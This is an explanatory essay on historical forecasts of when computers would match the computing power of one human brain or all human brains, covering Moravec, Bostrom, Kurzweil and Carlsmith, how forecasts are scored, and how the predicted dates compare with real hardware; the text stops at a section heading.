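# Predicted dates for computers overtaking human computing power, and how technology forecasts have turned out

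## What a technology forecast claims and how it is checked

Since the 1980s, engineers and writers have tried to predict the year in which a computer would match the human brain in calculating power. Most estimate how many calculations a brain performs each second, measure how quickly computers are getting faster, and extend that trend until computers reach the brain's speed. Some extend it further, to a machine that equals all human brains combined, and usually arrive at a date in the 2040s. Nobody can check those later dates yet, but people have long predicted dates for new technologies, and many of those forecasts can be checked because their dates have passed.

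In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined around 2049. In April 2017, the ride-hailing company Uber announced a network of electric air taxis that would take off vertically and that customers would summon with a button (Uber 2017). Uber expected a demonstration flight by 2020 and full-scale operations by 2023. Two years after the announcement, GeekWire reported in *Uber shows off latest concept air taxis* that commercial service would still begin in 2023, in Dallas-Fort Worth and Los Angeles. Uber had no air taxis in service at the end of 2023.

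Kurzweil and Uber predicted different sorts of things, though Uber's forecast may still be a warning about Kurzweil's. Kurzweil predicted how much computing speed a sum of money would buy, while Uber predicted a working business, which needed aircraft that did not exist yet, landing sites, chargers, control of the airspace and people willing to pay for the ride.

### Four different claims

A forecaster can claim that a technology is possible, that someone will build it, or that people will use it widely. Adding a date to any of these makes a further claim.

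Engineers have sometimes distinguished what can be built from what is worth building. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that manufacturers would soon be able to put tens of thousands of electronic parts on one chip. He was sure of the engineering, but he also asked under what circumstances anyone should build such a chip, and acknowledged that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller circuits.

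The difference also shows in a survey by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) questioned 82 experts about the future over several rounds, showing them a summary of the group's answers between rounds (a method called a Delphi study). They asked about the "feasibility (not necessarily acceptance)" of correcting some hereditary defects by altering genes, but about the "widespread and socially widely accepted use" of drugs that change personality. The drug item first read roughly "personality control drugs", and the median expert gave 2050 as the year by which it had an even chance of happening. Gordon and Helmer suspected that people were reading it in different ways, so they reworded it, and the median fell to 2000. They tightened the wording again and the median fell to 1983, a total shift of 67 years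 across questionnaires about two months apart. They thought the sharper wording had probably narrowed the spread of answers, but were much less sure that it explained the shift in the median, because the panel's membership had also changed.

The claims also require different evidence. One working example proves that a technology is possible, but checking whether people use it widely means deciding how many users count as "widely" and then counting them.

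In forecasts of when computers will match the brain, the most important distinction is between speed and ability. Kurzweil called sufficient hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability, since the software has to exist as well. His hardware forecast would therefore be correct if a computer reached his figure for computing speed on time, even if it couldn't do what a person does.

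### How to measure a computer's speed

The basic measure of computing power is operations per second, the number of elementary calculations, such as adding two numbers, that a computer performs each second. Older forecasts use calculations per second (cps) or millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Engineers now mostly use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Computers store floating-point numbers as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation, so that they can handle very large and very small quantities.

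Modern AI chips perform far more operations per second on short, imprecise numbers than on long, exact ones, so a figure in FLOP/s is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of number the manufacturer assumed. Kurzweil ignored this distinction when he converted the planned speed of IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer from calculations to floating-point operations one for one.

Another measure is price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil set the sum at $1,000, adjusted for inflation, and plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He estimated that price-performance had a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year when he was writing.

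A predicted date for a computer to overtake human computing power is imprecise without a stated budget. At equal price-performance, a laboratory with $100 million can buy 100,000 times the speed of a household's $1,000 machine, a difference of nearly 17 doublings. If speed per dollar doubles every 18 months, the laboratory reaches any given speed about 25 years before the household does.

### Moore's law

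Most talk about the growth of computing goes back to Moore's article, which was about the number of components on a chip rather than speed. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon on which a manufacturer prints many electronic components at once. Adding components to a chip made each one cheaper, until so many chips came out faulty that the cost per component rose again. In 1965, the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50. Moore observed that this number had been doubling every year, saw no reason for that to stop for at least ten years, and forecast that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

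Moore's graph had only four real data points, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *The End of Moore's Law*: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for the years 1962 to 1965. Moore expected ten more doublings over the next decade, which would bring the number to 65,536. His forecast was still remarkably close, as the number doubled nine times, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Better, Cheaper Chips*.

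Ten years later, Moore, who had by then co-founded Intel, revised the law. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 to three sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from better design, which left less of the chip's surface unused. Moore thought design could contribute perhaps another factor of four before its gains ran out. He expected the other two sources to continue, so he predicted that the rate would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

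The two-year version of Moore's law became the standard one, though people soon applied the name to other trends. Brooks lists versions for the switching speed of transistors, for memory chips and for disks, each with its own doubling time. He thinks the original law is now over because the features on a chip have become so small that they can hardly be halved again. Kurzweil also expected it to end by 2019, but he thought another technology, such as three-dimensional circuits, would take over and keep speed per dollar growing. Checking whether this has happened requires data on speed per dollar rather than transistor counts.

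### From a trend to a year

Once a forecaster has a requirement and a growth rate, the date follows from one line of arithmetic:

year = starting year + ln(required speed / present speed) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the yearly growth factor is the number by which speed multiplies each year. The formula gives the number of years it takes to close the gap at that rate.

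If the target is a thousand times faster than today's machine and speed doubles every 18 months, reaching it takes almost exactly ten doublings, or about 15 years. The same answer comes from the yearly growth factor, which is about 1.59. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91 and that of 1.59 is 0.46, and dividing the first by the second gives about 15. A forecast that starts in 2026 would therefore name 2041.

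Suppose the requirement was wrong and the target is really ten thousand times faster. The date then moves to 2046. A tenfold error shifts the date by five years, whether the original gap was a thousandfold or a trillionfold. Forecasters who disagree widely about the brain can therefore arrive at similar dates. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (a 2 followed by 16 zeros). In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used half that, and the date for matching all human brains was still 2049.

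The growth rate is less forgiving. An error there applies to every doubling along the way, so the damage increases with the size of the gap:

| Gap to close | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 10,000 times | 13 years | 20 years | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |

The formula also assumes a constant growth rate. Kurzweil instead fitted a curve on which the growth rate keeps rising. The doubling time calculated from his curve falls from a little over 14 months in 2000 to about 8 months in 2049. A reader judging how much to trust such a date should probably examine the growth assumption before the arguments about neurons.

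### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, we must be able to tell whether it came true, which is often difficult. In a November 1957 talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, made four predictions for the next ten years. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) is the printed version of the talk. One prediction was that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. Another was that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value".

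The chess prediction is easy to check. The world champion in 1967 was human, and Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), a blog post about the talk, points out that IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov over six games until 1997. The forecast was thirty years off, so it hardly matters that Deep Blue won a match and never held the title.

The music prediction is much harder to check, because Simon did not specify which critics, how many of them, or what counted as "considerable". In the same talk, he mentioned that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music and that a competent judge had found the results aesthetically interesting. Someone checking the forecast could have counted it as met almost immediately under a generous standard, or as still unmet decades later under a strict one.

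Like the music prediction, many old long-range forecasts are too vague to judge, as Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, found when it tried to learn from them. One of its examples is a 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. It is unclear how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. The dates were also changed in meaning. They come from the RAND survey, in which each expert gave a year by which the event had an even chance of happening, and the middle half of the answers fell between 1972 and 1988. This spread of opinion was later listed as the period in which the event was predicted to happen.

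When forecasts are worded clearly enough to check, the simplest score is the hit rate, the share that came true by their date. The hit rate ignores how close a miss was. Moore's forecast of 65,000 components would count as a miss, since nine doublings give only half that number. Measured as an error in years, it was only about one year too early, which is very accurate for a ten-year forecast. But the error in years can't be settled until the event happens. The RAND panel also forecast a date for a permanent Moon base for ten men, and because nobody has built one, that error grows by a year every year. Averaging only over events that eventually happened therefore makes forecasters look better than they were.

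A hit rate also doesn't reflect how sure the forecaster was. Someone who is right half the time was overconfident if they claimed 90% confidence, but well calibrated if they claimed 50%. Forecasters are well calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tested political experts in this way, used a score on which 0.01 means that stated probabilities and actual frequencies differed by about ten percentage points on average. Each RAND date was the year by which the panel gave an event an even chance of happening, so if the panel was well calibrated, about half of the events should happen after their dates. A forecast of "around 2049" with no probability attached cannot be scored for calibration.

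A forecaster can be well calibrated by giving coin tosses a 50% chance of heads, and can get a high hit rate by predicting things that everybody expects. A fair test therefore needs a baseline, a simple method that answers the same questions. The baseline might be random guessing, which gets a question with three possible answers right a third of the time, or extending the past trend in a straight line. Open Philanthropy found that old forecasting exercises seldom allow such a comparison.

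*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) provides a decent baseline for technologies with a long record of costs. It treats a generalised Moore's law as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by an average step plus a random shock, and the shocks are correlated over time. The paper tests this model on 53 technologies by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available in a past year and comparing the result with what followed. Once adjusted for the technology and the forecast horizon, the errors for many different technologies fit one common distribution. Because shocks accumulate, the range of plausible outcomes widens with the horizon. The date formula gives a single year, and on this evidence a forecaster who uses it should also give a range.

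## Dates for a computer that matches one human brain

Most of the predicted dates for matching a single brain fall between 2004 and 2030, so we can now compare nearly all of them with real machines. Neurons don't do arithmetic, so forecasters have to estimate how many operations per second would match a brain. They either find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scale up from the computing power that job takes, or count the signals that pass between neurons and decide how many operations each signal is equivalent to.

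### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, scaled up from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He had written vision programs for robots, so he knew roughly how much computing it takes to see. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and on his account each one reports edges or movement in its own small patch of the image. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to handle about ten images a second. Matching it therefore takes:

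1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec then estimated that the brain, with a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, was about 100,000 times as large as the retina. He multiplied his computing estimate for the retina by that ratio and got 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS, for the whole brain.

The retina half of the calculation is based on working programs, though they did only part of the retina's job. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed estimates of this kind for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). In a shorter version, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, he pointed out that the retina also anticipates motion, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adapts to different lighting. Neural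 networks that predict the retina's output more fully use something like 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Nobody has shown that the job needs that much computation, so these networks may be wasteful.

The multiplication by 100,000 is weaker. Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. It is based on the brain's volume relative to the retina's. By his counts, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so multiplying by the ratio of neurons, 1,000, would give 10^12 instead. He preferred volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones.

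His volume for the retina also looks wrong. He described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but an adult human retina covers roughly 11 square centimetres. With that area and his thickness, the brain is only about 3,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate drops to about 3 × 10^12. Open Philanthropy gives a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 for the scaling factor, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses (the connections between neurons) or energy use. Applying that range to Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. If speed doubles every 18 months, computers would reach the upper figure 15 years after the lower one.

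One of Moravec's two cross-checks on his brain estimate used chess. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his brain estimate. He thought Garry Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, so a brain estimate ten times higher would have fitted just as well with an efficiency of one three-hundredth.

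The other check concerned memory. A hundred trillion synapses at one byte each come to 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which is about the ratio computers had kept throughout their history. This shows that his speed and memory figures are in the usual proportion for a computer, but not that either figure is right.

### How Moravec's dates moved

Moravec's 1998 figure was his third estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s he had compared switching operations in the brain and in computer circuits and arrived at about 10^12 operations per second. The computers available to AI researchers ran at about 10^6, and his adviser, John McCarthy, thought those were already fast enough. Colleagues found Moravec's number horribly pessimistic.

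In 1974 Moravec reckoned that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match the human brain in about ten years, by wiring together a million single-chip computers for a few billion dollars. He still gave ten years in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). By the end of the decade he had given up on an Apollo-scale project and thought that an effort like the weapons laboratories' would take about 20 years. The fastest supercomputer passed 10^12 calculations per second in 1997, so the 20-year forecast was about right. The ten-year forecast depended on funding that nobody offered, so it's hard to call it wrong.

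For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec redid his estimate based on the retina and got 10^13. His later article *The Universal Robot* gives this as the power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. Assuming that costs kept falling at the same rate, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In 2004 he recalled the second prediction more loosely, as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.

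The supercomputer was built earlier than predicted. Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over 10^13 operations per second. Moravec dated this to 2004.

In 1998 he switched from neuron count to volume and raised the requirement to 10^14. He expected the largest supercomputers to exceed it within a decade, but doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when their hardware cost about $1,000. He expected that to happen in the 2020s, and home computers to reach human-like performance before 2030. The requirement was ten times that of 1988, but the date for a personal computer had hardly moved because computing costs had fallen faster than he had expected.

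Moravec's date also allowed for doublings to slow from one a year to about one every 18 months. In *Rise of the Robots*, he mentioned a new $1,600 laptop that ran at over 500 MIPS, or about 300 MIPS per $1,000. Getting from there to 100 million MIPS takes a little over 18 doublings. At the yearly doubling he saw in the late 1990s, a $1,000 machine would have reached that speed around 2017. At 18 months per doubling it would take until about 2026, and at two years until the mid-2030s.

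### Bostrom's range

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998, first written in 1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power by counting signals instead. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, about 100 signals per second across each synapse, and about five bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. He treated this as close to an upper limit, because many neurons seem to do the same thing at once, and used Moravec's 10^14 as the lower figure.

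The lower figure allows about 1,000 operations per second for each neuron. That is too few to simulate neurons one by one, so a programmer would need to optimise by replacing groups of about a thousand neurons with something simpler that behaves the same way. Bostrom thought people might know how to do this by the time they understood enough to simulate a brain at all.

To estimate the date, he started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and assumed a doubling time of either 12 or 18 months. At that rate, the world's fastest machine would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get a machine that fast. He also thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, which made his method less reliable for the later dates.

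Bostrom added four postscripts that record how the forecast was doing. In 1998 he noted that the US Department of Energy had ordered a 10^13 machine for 2000, which was on schedule or slightly ahead. In 2000 he reported that IBM was planning Blue Gene, at over 10^15, for about 2005. He also suggested tracking the computing power that $100 million buys, rather than the speed of single processors. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14, well short of the plan but above Moravec's estimate for the brain.

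That third postscript also gave a much higher estimate, based on Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate 10,000 neurons in fine biological detail, in real time, on a machine doing 2.28 × 10^13 operations per second. Bostrom scaled this to about 2 × 10^19 operations per second for a whole brain, but using his own count of 10^11 neurons gives a figure ten times higher. In the last postscript, from 2008, he explained that he had only outlined a case for superhuman AI by 2033, and that he put the probability of it arriving by then below 50%.

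### Kurzweil's three dates

Kurzweil gave at least three different dates for a $1,000 computer with the power of one human brain. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* named 2019. He estimated the brain's power at 2 × 10^16 operations per second by multiplying about 10^14 connections by 200 operations per second each, assuming that a connection needs five milliseconds to reset. Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, reported Kurzweil's date for brain-like computing power as 2020. A timeline of Kurzweil's predictions in the German magazine Computerwoche also gives 2020 as the year when $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second.

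The third date is 2023. It appears in Kurzweil's 2001 list of milestones, which A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004), and again with the formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, where the brain estimate is 10^16. Kurzweil kept the date although he had halved his brain estimate in between.

Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second is meant to be enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does, without copying every cell. For simulating each neuron and connection, he allowed 1,000 calculations per signal and got 10^19 calculations per second.

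Kurzweil's figures for later years disagree far more than his dates for one brain. In the magazine timeline, $1,000 buys a thousand brains' worth of computing in 2030, or 10^19 calculations per second. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reports that his 2005 book predicts 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000 in the early 2030s. The first figure is a hundred times the second for nearly the same year, so anyone checking Kurzweil's prediction for 2030 has to specify which one they are using.

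### Later estimates of the brain

Carlsmith asked a slightly different question from Moravec, Bostrom or Kurzweil. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any task the brain does, given the right software. He compared this to asking how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge like an existing steel one. An answer would not give the minimum number of bricks needed or make any number of bricks "equivalent" to steel.

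He consulted more than 30 experts and worked through four methods. The one he trusted most adds up the computing needed to imitate the signals between cells. Open Philanthropy gives these inputs:

- The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second.
- Each crossing might take 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
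- Working out when each of the 10^11 neurons fires might take 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which again gives 10^13 to 10^17.

He thought that learning probably fits inside the same range, and that chemical and other slower kinds of signalling add comparatively little.

Different assumed firing rates explain much of the disagreement with earlier forecasters. Bostrom assumed 100 signals a second at each synapse and Kurzweil assumed 200, while Carlsmith assumed at most one. Lowering Bostrom's rate to one signal a second, with everything else unchanged, reduces his upper estimate from 2.5 × 10^17 to 2.5 × 10^15.

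Carlsmith's second method, like Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain that computers can imitate. He used the visual cortex as well as the retina. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP for each picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. He scaled this up to a whole brain by guessing how much of the visual cortex does this job and how much more computing a network would need to do it as well as a person. He called these guesses "very made-up", and the highest set gave 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

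The third method uses physics to estimate an upper bound. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and an ideal computer using the same power could do about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. Matching a brain could take more, because the brain may not work by anything like ordinary FLOP, but Carlsmith thought this was unlikely.

The fourth method, from AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, measures communication instead of arithmetic. It uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark of how fast a computer can follow links through a huge random network. The closest equivalent in a brain is a signal crossing a synapse. AI Impacts multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 signals a second and got 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best computer on the November 2014 ranking reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the bottom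 of that range.

Renting enough hardware to match the brain's communication would have cost about $4,700 to $170,000 an hour at the time. AI Impacts guessed that the price would fall tenfold every four years and reach $100 an hour in roughly seven to thirteen years. Signals are easier to count than "operations", but this method leaves out everything that happens inside a neuron. Carlsmith also reported that eight top supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS, a ratio that would give the brain 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

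He thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10%. Other forecasters' estimates are more spread out. On Metaculus, a website where people enter numerical predictions, Anthony asked *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* The median of 122 forecasters was 1.1 × 10^17, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 3.6 × 10^14 to 3.1 × 10^19. At 18 months per doubling, computing power would take nearly 25 years to grow from the bottom of that range to the top.

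Recent estimates have not narrowed the range much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes its estimate of 10^15 directly from Carlsmith. *GATE* (2025) also starts from his figure in its economic model, but raises it to about 3 × 10^16 because the brain is so efficient, with an uncertainty of a factor of 100 either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, within a published range of 10^15 to 10^17. The first two estimates are based on Carlsmith's, so they add little independent support for it.

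Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, made a new, high estimate of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They simulated small balls of neurons, analysed the patterns of activity these could hold, and built a theory of how a brain might use them to store and process information. Some of their main simulations had only five or ten neurons. Extrapolating from those to 86 billion is a much bigger step than Moravec's extrapolation from the retina, and the result also depends on the brain working as their theory describes. I wouldn't change any date because of this estimate.

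### The dates against real hardware

The year a computer reached any of these speeds depends on the numerical precision used to measure them. Linpack, the standard test for ranking supercomputers, uses 64-bit numbers. Graphics cards, the cheapest source of arithmetic, do most of their arithmetic at 32 bits or fewer. Moravec had in mind instructions such as adding two ten-digit numbers, for which 32 bits is the closest modern match. But Bostrom allowed only about five bits per signal, which suggests that shorter numbers would be enough.

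Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999, peaks at about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 32 bits. It reaches about 1.1 × 10^14 at 16 bits, with sums kept at 32 bits, and about 9 × 10^14 at four bits. The RTX 5090, at $1,999, is a little under twice as fast at each precision. Inflation has roughly halved the value of the dollar since 1998, so the RTX 5090 is the fairer match for Moravec's $1,000. These prices exclude the rest of the computer, and shops have often charged more than the list price.

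Data-centre chips do less arithmetic per dollar than gaming cards. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, and in 2024 its chief executive put the price at $30,000 to $40,000. At the middle of that range, $1,000 buys about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a little over half of what the RTX 5080 gives at the same precision. Buyers pay the extra partly for links that let thousands of chips work together. In 2020 Carlsmith used the V100 for comparison, an older Nvidia chip that cost about $10,000 and did up to 10^14 FLOP/s. Reaching his 10^15 FLOP/s would have cost $100,000 in V100s, against about $15,000 in B200s.

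The table uses 64-bit Linpack results for the fastest machine and peak ratings of a single graphics card for hardware costing about $1,000.

| Forecast | Brain estimate (per second) | Predicted year | Fastest machine | Hardware at about $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million machine before 2010; $1,000 computer by 2030 | 2002 | 2017 (32-bit) |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Supercomputers by about 2008; home computers before 2030 | 2005 | 2024 (16-bit); 2025 (32-bit, in 1998 dollars) |
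| Bostrom, lower | 10^14 | 2004 to 2008, fastest machine | 2005 | As above |
| Bostrom, upper | 10^17 | 2015 to 2024, fastest machine | 2018 | Not yet |
| Kurzweil, 1999 book | 2 × 10^16 | 2019, for $1,000 | 2013 | Not yet |
| Kurzweil's timeline in Computerwoche | 10^16 | 2020, for $1,000 | 2011 | Not yet |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* | 10^16 | 2023, for $1,000 | 2011 | Not yet |

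Moravec's 1988 dates were too late, and his date for the personal computer was off by about 13 years. His 1998 dates were accurate. Both of Bostrom's ranges contain the year the fastest machine reached the required speed, though he didn't trust Moore's law past 2012. The fastest machine's speed doubled about every 15 months between 1997 and 2018, midway between the two doubling times he assumed.

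Kurzweil's predicted dates were all too early. Supercomputers passed his figures years before those dates, but his predictions were for $1,000 of computing. The RTX 5090 falls short of 10^16 operations per second by a factor of six even at four-bit precision, and by a factor of nearly 100 at 32-bit. His 2005 formula has $1,000 buying 10^14 around 2016 or 2017, so by 2025 real hardware was eight or nine years behind it at 32-bit. The formula assumes that growth accelerates, but growth in consumer hardware has slowed. A $699 card did about 1.1 × 10^13 at 32-bit in 2017, so speed per dollar rose about three and a half times by 2025, doubling roughly every four years.

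J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, made a correct forecast in 2007 but wrongly abandoned it two years later. In his book *Beyond AI*, he averaged Moravec's two figures to about 3 × 10^13 operations per second and expected a $1,000 machine with that speed around 2020. In a 2009 post for the Foresight Institute, he wrote that graphics cards had overtaken his forecast, since about $500 now bought a couple of trillion operations per second. A hobbyist could have built a machine with the forecast speed that year, but it would have taken about 16 cards and $8,000. The first $699 card to do almost 3 × 10^13 operations per second at 32 bits came out in 2020.

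### What would have to be wrong

The supercomputer dates would be wrong only if the brain estimate were far too low. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, passed 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 64-bit precision in 2024, well over a thousand times Carlsmith's central figure. Going by the Metaculus numbers, the chance that this isn't enough to match a human brain is still between 25% and 50%.

The requirement could be that high if the brain depends on the timing of signals to within microseconds, as owls' hearing does. A single neuron might also do so much internal processing that only a large neural network can imitate it, which could bring the total to around 10^21, according to Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower requirement more convincing. Neurons are noisy and many seem to duplicate each other's work, so imitating every one may be unnecessary. Marvin Minsky, one of the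 founders of AI research, thought the computers of the 2000s were already adequate, which would make every date in the table too late. Hall put the requirement implied by Minsky's view at 10^11 operations per second.

The $1,000 dates are more sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. At 32-bit precision, the RTX 5090 has only just reached Moravec's estimate of 10^14, so if the estimate were even three times higher, his $1,000 machine would not exist yet. At the recent pace of one doubling every four years, a tenfold error shifts the date by about 13 years, whereas Moravec would have expected a shift of three to five.

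None of these dates account for memory, because they count only speed. Moravec estimated that matching a human brain would take 10^14 bytes of memory as well as 10^14 instructions per second, and he expected computers to keep the old ratio of one byte for each instruction per second. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about one three-thousandth of the memory he specified. Bostrom considered memory too, but concluded that speed would be harder to achieve. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse for simulations of mammal brains, where the main hardware limits are now memory capacity and the rate at which chips can exchange data. Moravec's forecast therefore held for speed, but no $1,000 machine yet has the memory he thought it would need.

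## Dates for a computer that matches all human brains together

Forecasters estimate the computing power of all human brains by multiplying their figure for one brain by the number of people. Kurzweil used ten billion people, which adds about 33 doublings to the target. If speed per dollar doubled every year, $1,000 would buy the power of all human brains 33 years after it bought the power of one. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil allowed only 26 years, from 2023 to 2049, because he expected the doublings to speed up, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. Doubling once a year from 2023 would put the date at about 2056.

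### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues that each generation of technology helps people build the next. Engineers design chips on computers, so faster computers should let them design still faster ones sooner. He accepts that any single technology improves slowly, then rapidly, then levels off as it nears its limits, but he thinks a new one takes over each time. He counts five computing technologies so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, the only one Moore's law describes.

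Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's plot of 49 machines curves upwards because their doubling time kept shrinking. He calls this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate grows exponentially.

He backed the curve with a small model, in which V is computing speed per dollar, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and a and b are constants:

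V = a × W

yearly increase in W = b × V

Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which gives ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. To make it accelerate, Kurzweil added N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumed that N also grows exponentially:

yearly increase in W = b × N × V

The percentage growth rate of knowledge now rises in step with spending. So in his own model, progress accelerates only as long as spending on computers keeps growing exponentially.

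Kurzweil also solved this equation incorrectly. His printed solution has the form (B^(c × t))^(d × t), where t is time, which simplifies to B^(c × d × t²). The growth rate of that curve rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. The equation he started from does lead to a double exponential, and the slip doesn't affect his dates, which come from a separate formula that he fitted to the machines:

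calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11)

This gives one calculation every 28 hours for 1900 and 2.5 billion a second for 2000. The model offers a reason for the curve to bend upwards, but Kurzweil chose the 6, the 3.4 and the 11 to match twentieth-century machines rather than deriving them from the model. He then assumed the curve would keep bending for another half century.

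The date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If growth had stayed at the formula's rate for 2000, a doubling about every 14 months, $1,000 would buy the power of all human brains in 2068. A doubling every year gives 2056, and a doubling every two years gives 2112.

The engineer Dan Luu thinks Kurzweil fitted curves to the shape of his data without asking what produced it. Luu examined a related chart of computer cost and transistor size, in which Kurzweil combined a series of points from the silicon era with one much older point. Luu thinks the fitted curve is a cubic, and that the old point makes it bend upwards at the recent end. Kurzweil then treated the bend as exponential.

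Chip growth seemed to accelerate for a while around 2000. Luu, who was following the industry's plans at the time, remembers that this happened because companies raced to beat a published industry roadmap based on Moore's law. Engineers expected the burst to be temporary. They also expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual gains in speed, partly because shrinking a transistor would no longer cut its power use in proportion. Luu says lecturers were already teaching this to undergraduates.

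Only part of this criticism applies to the 49 machines. Their chart has many early points, so no single one creates the bend, and computing did speed up over the twentieth century. But Luu is still right that past acceleration is weak evidence for future acceleration if engineers can name the reasons it will stop.

Real hardware has fallen far behind Kurzweil's formula, which predicts about 1.1 × 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2026. He assumed that from 2000 onwards computers would mostly do neural-network calculations, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, so the fairest comparison is with a graphics card doing low-precision arithmetic. Even at four-bit precision, the RTX 5080 reaches only about 1/120 of the predicted speed. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 closes less than half of that gap.

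### From 2049 to 2045

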